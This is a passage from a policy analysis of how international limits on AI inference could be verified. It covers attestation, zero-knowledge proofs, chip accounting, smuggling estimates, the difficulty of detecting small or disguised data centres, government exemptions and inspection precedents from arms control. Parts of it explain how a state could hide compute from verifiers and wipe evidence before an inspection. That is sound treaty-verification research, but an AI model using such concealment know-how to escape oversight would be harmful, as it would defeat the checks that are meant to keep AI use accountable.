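Physical attacks on protected machines are practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two, disclosed in 2025, that extract secrets through a device fitted to the machines' memory. It notes that guarded data centres are better protected, but at a classified site the guards work for the inspected state. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation contains no evidence that the site prevents physical attacks.

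*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several GPUs, as large models require. One of the two systems proposed by Harack and colleagues uses confidential computing, but it requires both sides to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Without that inspection and monitoring, an attestation from a classified site would be weak evidence.

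A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular computation produced a particular result, while keeping secret whichever inputs the prover chooses. It doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The agency could generate the proof on its own machines and carry the file across the air gap, so no foreign computer would need to process the prompts.

Checking a proof takes little computation, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies producing one as the bottleneck. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and just over two seconds to check the proof. It also presents a method that takes milliseconds but reveals some of the model's weights, so it would not suit a secret model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which deals with proofs about training, reports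 about 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model.

These times are manageable if the verifier only needs a sample. *A system overview* cites a proving time of 803 seconds on one A100 chip for a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip could produce 3,200 proofs in about a month. Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times as much work per proof, so producing the same number in a month would occupy only about ten of the example site's 10,000 chips. That projection assumes that the work per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has for small models.

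Current proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce the exact rounding of an AI chip. Combining them with Cankaya's prediction software is an unsolved problem. The proofs also usually reveal the model's general structure, which an agency might want to hide. To show compliance with a use ban, the agency would have to prove that an agreed filter had approved each sampled prompt, and the proof would be no more reliable than the filter. A proof covers only the computation that the agency chose to record, so the verifier would still need taps or other evidence that the records were complete.

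## How much undeclared inference a limit could tolerate

Network taps, replay and cryptographic proofs only work on chips that a verifier knows about. The undeclared residual is the capacity left over after every declaration and check. It includes sites that a government hides and, if there is an exemption, sites that it openly declines to account for. No method reduces the residual to zero, so negotiators need to know how large it could be and how much of it their limit could tolerate.

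### Counting chips from the factory

One way to estimate hidden capacity is to count the chips that factories have made and subtract those with a known owner or location. This works fairly well because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because several smaller sites can share one training run. Inference is even easier to divide, since each copy of a model can run separately on a few chips.

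Koopmanschap and Barten used public data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owner. It attributed about 1.1 million more to China as a whole, which left 3.4 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, but that roughly a million chips would still be missing. Chips are harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it had looked only for large sites.

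Smuggling has already produced a gap of similar size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the export side, Epoch added up the diverted chips described in indictments and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

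In one alleged case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found only about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 at this one company would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or eleven of the example sites. Press reports have not established where the missing GPUs went.

The military does not necessarily hold the smuggled chips, and one reported buyer made electrical appliances. But Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which draws on thousands of procurement documents, reports that some advanced American chips reach the Chinese armed forces. Neither source gives the number of chips the armed forces hold.

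Epoch AI's median is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The stock has grown since then, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth of 2.25 times a year, which would bring the total close to 50 million by the end of 2026. The table compares several possible gaps with the 10,000-chip example site.

| Possible gap in the accounts | H100-equivalents | Number of example sites |
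|---|---|---|
| 1% error in a stock of 20 million | 200,000 | 20 |
| 1% error in a stock of 50 million | 500,000 | 50 |
| Smuggling into China, low estimate | 290,000 | 29 |
| Smuggling into China, median estimate | 660,000 | 66 |
| Smuggling into China, high estimate | 1.6 million | 160 |
| Chips still missing after further tracing (Koopmanschap and Barten) | about 1 million | about 100 |

These gaps overlap, so they should not be added together. A 1% error means that counting alone can't rule out 200,000 hidden chips, not that anyone is hiding them. Honest counting mistakes partly cancel out across many companies, but deliberate concealment always pushes the count in the same direction.

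Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and a large reprocessing plant can handle about 8,000 kilograms a year. A 1% measurement error at such a plant is 80 kilograms a year, or enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore backs up its accounting of the material with cameras, seals and inspectors. A verifier shut out of a classified AI site would have to rely on the site's accounts alone.

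The count is least reliable for chips shipped before tracking began. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that smuggled chips may have left no formal records. An owner could also report working chips as scrapped. At an illustrative write-off rate of 2% a year, false reports could hide up to 400,000 chips annually from a stock of 20 million. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

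If the parties tracked all new production, the hidden stock would wear out, because AI chips usually last only a few years. It would also shrink as a share of the total, as long as the declared stock kept growing. A limit that froze the declared stock would remove this second effect.

### Satellites, power readings and human sources

Chip accounting gives a total but doesn't show where the chips are. To find a particular site, a rival government has to look for the building or for people who know about it. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how hard this is for sites of different sizes, and Koopmanschap and Barten attribute most of the differences to the cooling equipment each size needs.

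| Site size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How hard to find (Scher and colleagues) | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Easy | A very large building, electrical substations and transmission lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably fairly easy | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
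| Under 100 | Under 0.1 MW | Possibly very hard | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and for the smaller sites they assume help from the host country, whose authorities would search sales records, interview technicians and require owners to report their chips. Those authorities have little reason to look for a hidden site that belongs to their own government. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidating chips under national supervision may not reassure rivals if a state undermines its own search. The lower half of the table is therefore probably optimistic for sovereign systems.

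The evidence for the 10-megawatt level is also thin, because it comes from one open-source project that tested whether an automatic classifier could recognise data centres. The classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that its searches can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and that these could add up to a significant amount of computing.

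Epoch AI also has advantages that it would lack in searching for a secret programme. Its *Methodology* describes a search that begins with news, satellite imagery and earlier research, then uses planning documents and company disclosures to fill in the details. A classified site may have produced no press coverage or public permit. Epoch AI says that even with a perfect description of a building, it may not know who uses the computers inside.

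Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night. Cryptocurrency mines do too, however, and American officials have identified 137 of them, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. A verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government could refuse. Satellite images can show the large transmission lines that feed the biggest sites. Scher and colleagues note that aluminium smelters need similar lines, and suggest that inspectors visit every smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. An operator could bury the cables, but satellite images would probably show the digging.

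Better chips will make these physical searches harder. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a data centre in Nebraska, estimates that the centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each, for the third quarter of 2028. These figures exclude cooling. At 0.44 kilowatts each, 10 megawatts would power almost 23,000 H100-equivalents. A site with the same capacity as the example site would need only 4.4 megawatts, well below the level at which satellite detection is reliable.

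Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a government concealing sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues mention that known data centres could also contain hidden rooms. A verifier could look for these by comparing the floor plan with suppliers' records of cooling and electrical equipment.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground sites or disguised industrial buildings. Their paper, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could run 100,000 H100s there. It found that satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but analysts would struggle to identify the source of the sound. The best chance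 of detection would come during construction, because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables.

Their main reason for doubting the underwater route is maintenance, which is a weaker objection for inference than for training. One of Meta's training runs, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A training run may have to stop when a part fails, whereas an inference site loses only the copies of the model that were using that part. Microsoft left a sealed capsule of 864 ordinary servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of them failed. But that capsule drew only 240 kilowatts. At Teague and colleagues' figure of about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the example site would need around 60 such capsules.

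Dividing the chips among locations on land would be simpler. The example site's 10,000 chips would fit in 100 containers, one on each of 100 military bases, and each container would look like ordinary equipment. An agency could still run thousands of copies of a model this way, but it would have to transport and maintain the containers without attracting attention.

Workers may reveal a data centre that satellites miss. Building and running one takes electricians, cooling engineers, equipment suppliers and technicians, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every size of site, but they could become less useful as AI takes over more of the work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which is about AI companies, argues that AI workforces could make large engineering projects much easier to keep secret. The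 same might be true of a military programme, since AI systems could design the site and run its software, though people would still have to install the machines.

### What the example site could do

AI 2027's forecast treats H100-equivalents as a strong proxy for inference capacity, but actual output depends on the model, the software and the speed of the chips' memory. In early 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually complete set of figures for its service. In one day, the service produced 168 billion tokens of output on an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That is a little over 1,000 output tokens a second per chip, and the chips' work also included reading users' prompts.

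At the same rate, the example site could produce about 10 million tokens a second. If one software agent writes 100 tokens a second, the site could run 100,000 agents at once. With a model that needs ten times as much computation per token, it could run 10,000. The table applies the same arithmetic to a 1% error in a stock of 20 million.

| | Example site (10,000) | 1% error (200,000) |
|---|---|---|
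| Power | 10–15 MW | 200–300 MW |
| Output with DeepSeek's 2025 model | 10 million tokens a second | 200 million tokens a second |
| Agents at 100 tokens a second | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Agents with a model ten times as costly to run | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Newer software would raise these numbers, while agents that read long documents or large codebases would lower them, possibly by a lot. Even so, the chips missed through an error that looks small in the world's chip accounts could run more AI workers at once than any research institute has staff. A rival would probably find the 200,000 chips if they were all in one place, but would be much less likely to find them at 200 sites of 1,000 each.

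### What an exemption does to the total

The residual comes from chips that outsiders can't find. An exemption for government use can weaken a limit even when everyone knows where the chips are, because the owner may be able to change what qualifies.

Suppose the world uses 100 units of inference, 95 commercial and 5 governmental. Planned classified capacity in the United States suggests a government share of a few per cent there, so 5 is plausible. If a treaty halves commercial use and exempts governments, and government use stays at 5, the total falls to 52.5, a cut of 47.5%.

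Now suppose that governments relabel 25 units of work that companies would otherwise have to give up as national security work. A defence ministry could do this by taking over a company's research contract or moving racks of chips into a government cloud region. Commercial use is still 47.5 units, as the treaty requires, but government use has risen to 30. The total is 77.5, so the cut is only 22.5%.

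The result also depends on how the treaty defines the commercial ceiling. In the case above, the ceiling is fixed at 47.5 units, so each relabelled unit adds a full unit to the total. If the treaty instead halved whatever was still commercial after the relabelling, 70 units would become 35, the total would be 65, and the cut would be 35%.

| Case | Commercial | Governmental | Total | Cut | Government share |
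|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 95 | 5 | 100 | – | 5% |
| Limit, no relabelling | 47.5 | 5 | 52.5 | 47.5% | 10% |
| Fixed ceiling, 25 units relabelled | 47.5 | 30 | 77.5 | 22.5% | 39% |
| Ceiling recalculated after relabelling | 35 | 30 | 65 | 35% | 46% |

The second method preserves more of the cut but leaves governments with a larger share of what remains. A state that wanted to shift computing from companies to its armed forces might welcome either method.

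Exempt use could also grow without any relabelling. If it grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate AI 2027 projected for the world's AI computing, 5 units would become 25 after two years and 57 after three. With commercial use held at 47.5, the total after three years would exceed the original 100. An exemption that looked harmless at signing would have cancelled the whole cut, even if no one had hidden any chips. A ceiling on exempt capacity would prevent this, if other states could check it.

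### How the purpose of the limit changes the answer

How much hidden inference a treaty can tolerate depends on how much is needed to cause harm and how quickly other states would notice it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets an ideal of detecting a breach before the violator gains a "meaningful unauthorized advantage". Roughly, this means that the hidden capacity multiplied by the time to detection should be less than the computation needed to cause the harm.

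Suppose a prohibited project needs 100 million chip-hours. The example site would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, while a site with 200,000 chips would take three weeks. If rivals usually need a year to find a hidden site, they could tolerate the smaller site but not the larger one. The 100 million figure is invented, and there is no reliable real figure for any of the purposes a limit might have.

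If the aim is to **reduce total use**, for example to save electricity, a small amount of undeclared inference hardly matters. If 1% of the world's inference is hidden and the rest is halved, the total still falls by 49.5%. A fixed exemption for governments would be nearly as harmless, if they did not relabel commercial work as government work or expand their own use.

A limit meant to **slow automated AI research** could tolerate much less. Larsen and Dean's scheme would let companies use 15% of their computing for research on new capabilities. Epoch AI compares its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents with xAI's total at the end of 2025. A company of that size could use about 99,000 for this research. A hidden site with 200,000 would have twice the research computing of a company that followed the rules, and the example site would have a tenth. A tenth might be acceptable,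 unless the hidden site had better algorithms or could use everyone else's published research.

To **prevent cyberattacks**, a limit could tolerate almost no undeclared inference. Sixteen H100s can hold a leading open model, and at DeepSeek's rate they could run about 160 agents. A small cluster would be less efficient, but even a tenth as many agents could search for flaws in a rival's software around the clock. Since 16 chips are nearly impossible to find, a limit on the quantity of inference can't prevent such attacks. It could still reduce their number, because an attacker with fewer chips can examine fewer targets.

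**Limiting military advantage** depends on how much capacity each side has relative to the other. If each has a million military H100-equivalents and one side hides another 200,000, it has a 20% advantage. If a treaty cuts both declared forces to 100,000, the same hidden chips give the cheater three times as much capacity as its rival. Deeper cuts therefore need better detection. The same problem is familiar from nuclear disarmament, where a few hidden warheads matter much more when declared arsenals are at zero than when they number in the thousands.

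### Whether an exemption defeats the limit

One argument that an exemption would be fatal to the limit is that the government that benefits also decides what to call its work, as in the relabelling example. Another is that the exemption would cover the systems that rivals fear most. A limit on shopping assistants and office software does little to reassure a government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks. That government may respond by expanding its own exempt systems, and its rival will then do the same.

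Supporters of an exemption can reply that most AI computing is commercial, and that a treaty covering 95% of inference is better than none. Governments may also refuse to sign without an exemption. These arguments are strong if the treaty is meant to reduce total use or slow companies down, but weak if it is meant to limit military advantage, because it would then exempt the inference it was supposed to limit.

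The 1963 treaty that left out underground nuclear tests, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, shows that whether an exemption is tolerable depends on the treaty's goal. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public alarm. But the exemption let the United States and the Soviet Union keep developing new weapons, and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

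The case against an exemption grows stronger as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computing needed for dangerous capabilities to fall, so an amount of undeclared inference that is tolerable today may not be in a few years. The issue also arose in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. One participant proposed that officials from each country work inside the other's laboratories and keep important discoveries secret from the public. Another replied that if those laboratories found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know it, and each could secretly run superintelligent systems on hardware the other had never found.

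Such a deal could still hold if both governments thought the systems too dangerous to run even in secret. But as the second participant noted, that requires much more conviction than agreeing to a treaty the other side can check. Each government would have to hold back while believing its rival might not.

Participants in the discussion also disagreed about how likely a breakthrough on modest hardware is. Another participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, though this is one person's judgement. If the estimate is right, a hidden project with 1% of the world's chips would make few discoveries of its own and would fall behind unless it could copy results from elsewhere. But a limit on commercial computing would also slow the laboratories that the hidden project was trying to catch, so the project would not need to move as fast.

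A more practical argument for tolerating an exemption is that classified systems have so far depended on commercial models. If companies stopped developing stronger models, even exempt agencies would have fewer new ones to install. This constrains agencies for now, but governments could reduce their dependence by training their own models, and agencies could still run more copies of the models they have already installed.

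The example site's owner could easily redirect its chips from translating intercepted messages to AI research, and the site's idle time in a normal month alone amounts to about 7,200 chips running continuously. A verifier who considered a classified site less threatening because of its existing work would be relying on the owner's intentions.

The case for tolerating an exemption is strongest when the exempt capacity is small and stays small, and when the limit is aimed at total use or commercial development. None of these conditions is guaranteed. Exempt capacity would not stay small under an open-ended exemption, even if every government were honest, because ordinary growth could cancel the limit's cut within three years. Hidden capacity is harder to bound because public evidence does not rule out hundreds of thousands of unaccounted-for chips. A treaty aimed at AI research or military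 advantage might not survive a secret project of that size.

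## How inspectors have been admitted to secret sites

Satellites and sales records could leave hundreds of thousands of chips unaccounted for, so a verifier who wanted a more certain count would have to enter the sites. Armed forces have given foreigners access to secret sites and weapons before. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a right to enter almost any site, and New START let American and Russian officers get close to each other's nuclear missiles. In the Trilateral Initiative, engineers looked for a way to measure secret plutonium parts without revealing their design. Governments negotiated all three voluntarily, whereas the UN Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq.

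### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons since 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the sites that states have declared. Any member state that suspects a violation can also ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any facility on another member's territory, including an undeclared military one. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes these inspections as a safety net.

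A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires its council to agree by consensus before a challenge inspection can start.

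*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, from the Verification Annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure for inspecting a state that another state has accused of breaking the convention. The inspection team includes no nationals of either state, although the accusing state may send an observer. The accusing state draws a perimeter on a map, at least 10 metres outside any building. The inspected state may propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole requested area.

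| Time limit | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The OPCW tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after landing | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after landing | The state accepts the perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 hours after landing | The state brings the team to the perimeter |
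| 72 hours after the team reaches the site | If talks have failed, the state's own perimeter becomes final |
| 108 hours after landing | The state gives access inside the perimeter that the accuser requested |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends unless the state agrees to extend it |

While the two sides negotiate, inspectors can watch the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples in a 50-metre band around the site.

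Inside the site, the state and the inspection team negotiate what each inspector may see, under an arrangement called managed access. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances or their breakdown products are present. It can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number of rooms to enter. If they may enter 20 of a building's 200 rooms, the state can't know which ones to clean up, but the inspectors have only a 10% chance of entering a single incriminating room.

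The state must still allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, and it may not use secrecy to hide a violation. If it closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing inside is relevant, such as by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. In their final report, the inspectors assess how far the state cooperated.

British officials tested these rules in practice inspections at their own government's secret sites. They concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access if staff prepared carefully. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful. Seven other countries, including the United States, India and Pakistan, had run trials by 2002. But Tucker notes that the trial teams had only about ten members, while a large military site might need many more. The hosts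 had also volunteered, so the trials show that managed access can protect secrets but provide much less evidence about whether it would catch a government that was hiding something.

### The American power to refuse

When the United States wrote the convention into domestic law, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, it allowed the President to deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". This goes further than the convention, which lets a state restrict access for security reasons but requires it to offer some access and other evidence in place of what it withholds.

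The same law makes it illegal to obstruct an authorised inspection. Without consent to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that someone has broken the law. The warrant requirement mainly protects private companies. The presidential power matters more for a government's own classified site, and Congress could easily attach a similar clause to an AI treaty. Other governments would then probably want one too.

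No president has had to use the power against a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no member had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Yet by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Tucker thought states held back to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid provoking a request in return.

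Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France launched air strikes. Greengarden (2020) argues for using the convention's own procedure in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The OPCW has instead sent special missions to Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere, under arrangements made for each case. Trapp writes that the convention's methods for handling violations worked well until the attacks in Syria, after which geopolitical rivalry polarised its governing bodies.

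The right to demand an inspection may still have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure how many. But by May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies that teams could use. An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections to find hidden chips would depend on a procedure that governments have been unwilling to use for 28 years.

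### Counting covered warheads under New START

New START gave the United States and Russia regular access to each other's bases without either having to accuse the other of a violation. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to reduce its forces to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), the two governments kept an extensive shared database of the weapons' locations, numbers and technical characteristics. They updated the full data twice a year and reported changes in between, sending more than 25,000 notices by early 2023.

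Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, a permanent code much like a serial number. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the owner apply the code with its own technology, so no foreign device had to touch the missile. The owner copied the code onto the missile's canister or launcher. Inspectors had a right to read the code, but their escort chose where they stood.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, and eight for places such as storage sites and repair plants. A visit to a missile base went roughly as follows:

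1. The team landed at an agreed airport and named the base within four hours.
2. The host froze the movement of missiles there and brought the team to the site.
3. The host handed over a scale map and stated how many warheads each missile carried.
4. The inspectors chose a missile.
5. The host's crew exposed its front section, with a cover over each warhead.
6. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the number with the declaration.

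If the host said one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. The covers hid the warheads' design, and the agreed map boundaries kept inspectors out of the rest of the base.

This was more accurate than the method in the earlier START I treaty, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, however many it really carried. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that in July 2009 the official START I data showed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

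A few inspections could be informative because there were so few missiles. If a state had overloaded a tenth of its missiles, ten random counts would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. The two sides made 328 inspections in total. They also learned things the treaty did not require them to know. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, said the visits helped American intelligence understand Russia's forces and their organisation. Long considered this a benefit, but it would be a drawback for a government deciding whether to admit inspectors to an AI site.

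Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. In the speech announcing the suspension, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites after helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Whether or not he meant it, his complaint matches the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections will help an enemy attack. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own.

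According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits but might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. They had to rely on national technical means, which could still reveal a large breach but left a small one in doubt.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, and President Trump had said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but the two governments did not reach a deal before the deadline. Trump called for a new treaty the day it expired (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). The inspection procedures had worked for nine years, but the political relationship failed. Verifiers could lose access to AI sites in the same way, and satellites would be less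 useful for monitoring those sites than they are for monitoring missile silos.

### Measuring plutonium behind an information barrier

New START's inspectors counted objects that the host said were warheads, and mostly took the host's word for what was under the covers. The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 1996, tried to verify more. It sought a way for international inspectors to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons had gone into storage and stayed there. The plutonium would often still be shaped like a weapon part. Its shape, mass and isotopes were secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other states build nuclear weapons, so inspectors from those states could not see the measurements.

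The proposed solution was an information barrier. A technician would put a sealed container into a shielded chamber, where detectors measured the gamma rays and neutrons coming from it. A computer inside the barrier compared the readings with values that the parties had agreed in advance. In one Russian-built design there were three questions:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons material?
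- Is there more than 2 kilograms of it?

The inspector saw only a green or red light for each. The barrier erased the readings afterwards, and it shut down if anyone opened it during a measurement. The inspector would then seal the container, so on later visits inspectors only had to confirm the seal was intact.

The host feared that the device would store or transmit secrets, and the inspectors feared that it would show a green light regardless of what was in the container. No government would let foreign electronics leave the country after they had been near a weapon part, so the host would normally build the device and keep it after use. The inspectors could study the plans, test the device on plutonium whose properties were not secret, and seal it between visits.

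The inspectors could also ask for several copies of the measuring device. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and five to take home and dismantle before any copy has measured a secret object. A host that rigs one copy succeeds only if the inspectors use that copy, a 10% chance. Rigging two lowers the chance to about 9%, because the inspectors may dismantle the second one and find the tampering, and rigging more lowers it further. The calculation assumes that dismantling always exposes tampering, which is easier to guarantee for a simple circuit than for a modern processor.

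In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a device with an information barrier, which checked the secret plutonium in a real weapon component without displaying the measurements. The test could not confirm that a component had come from a particular warhead, because any large enough piece of weapons plutonium would have passed.

The initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement to use the system. The three parties declared the technical work largely complete, but the United States and Russia had new governments with other priorities and had not agreed on how much plutonium each would submit or for how long. Russian engineers still finished the device they had been developing for the initiative and demonstrated it in 2009.

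Later experiments focused on making the barriers easier to trust. Britain and Norway designed one together, so that a state without nuclear weapons could help build it. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, who worked on verification at Princeton, presented a device based on the 6502, a processor from 1975. The chip's makers are very unlikely to have planted a hidden function for cheating at warhead inspections decades later. It has about 3,500 transistors, few enough for an inspector to check under a microscope.

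Another Princeton group devised a method that avoids recording the secret. The host loads each detector with a hidden starting count, chosen so that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead bring every detector to the same total. The inspector then sees a flat result and learns nothing about the design, whereas a fake leaves a visible pattern. To stop the host from preparing special detectors for a fake, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. The group tested the idea on metal cubes in 2016. The method still requires one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, and no treaty uses it.

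### What managed access would protect at an AI site

An inspection on the chemical weapons model could establish some useful facts at the 10,000-chip example site, which would have 1,250 servers with eight chips each. In 84 hours, one team working around the clock would have about four minutes per server, so a few teams could check every server or open a random sample. The agency could clear away papers, switch off screens and shut the code-breaking room next door.

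New START's covers would need some changes to work for AI servers. They worked for missiles because the treaty counted every missile warhead as one, whatever its power. AI chips differ greatly in speed, so an inspector who saw only closed boxes could mistake eight new chips for eight old ones. The host would have to expose enough of each server for the inspector to identify the type of chip.

If the rules covered what the chips compute, managed access would let the agency hide the evidence, because it allows a host to log off its computers. That matters less at a chemical plant, where computers are usually incidental and logging them off doesn't hide a tank of nerve agent. At the example site, the evidence is inside the computers. The time limits would also help the agency. It would have up to five days between learning the inspection's location and opening the doors, and could erase a model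 and its logs in the first few hours. A plant that made a banned chemical, by contrast, may leave traces in drains and soil long after production stops.

Monitoring the exits would not help much either. The Verification Annex exempts people and their private cars from exit checks. That makes sense when inspectors are looking for something as large as a production line, but a person could carry out a leading model on a drive in their pocket.

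### Why computation can't be counted like missiles

Nuclear inspectors rely on bookkeeping as well as on visits, and the same method would work for chips:

missing chips = opening stock + arrivals − departures − chips counted at the end

If the example site starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 1,200 and ships out 700, it should have 10,500. If inspectors find 10,450, the owner has to explain 50 missing chips, enough for three clusters at the draft treaty's registration limit.

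*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that states must submit for each facility. Krawec's AI version would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling. She considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Her proposal is for companies, so applying it to a classified site would also raise the problem of secrecy.

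Krawec gives her highest rating to a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments, which researchers could build without any government's consent. The database would include Amazon's announcement of 100,000 GPUs for classified work, but probably little about where they went. The IAEA's conclusions are reliable largely because it compares what states report, what its own inspectors find, and what it learns elsewhere. At a closed AI site, the inspectors' findings would be missing, and the other two kinds of information would often come from the same government.

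The bookkeeping fails for computation because chip-hours leave nothing behind to count. Uranium that leaves one container has to be somewhere, and a missile that inspectors see one day will probably still exist the next. But if the example site's owner declares 2 million of its 7.2 million monthly chip-hours, an inspector who arrives the following week will find the same chips in the same racks whether they spent the other 5.2 million idle or searching for flaws in a rival's software.

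Countries can enforce a treaty against past events if those events leave evidence outside the owner's control. Around 300 stations monitor for nuclear tests, and analysts can locate an explosion from the waves and particles it releases. Inference produces heat and draws power, but both look much the same for permitted and prohibited work.

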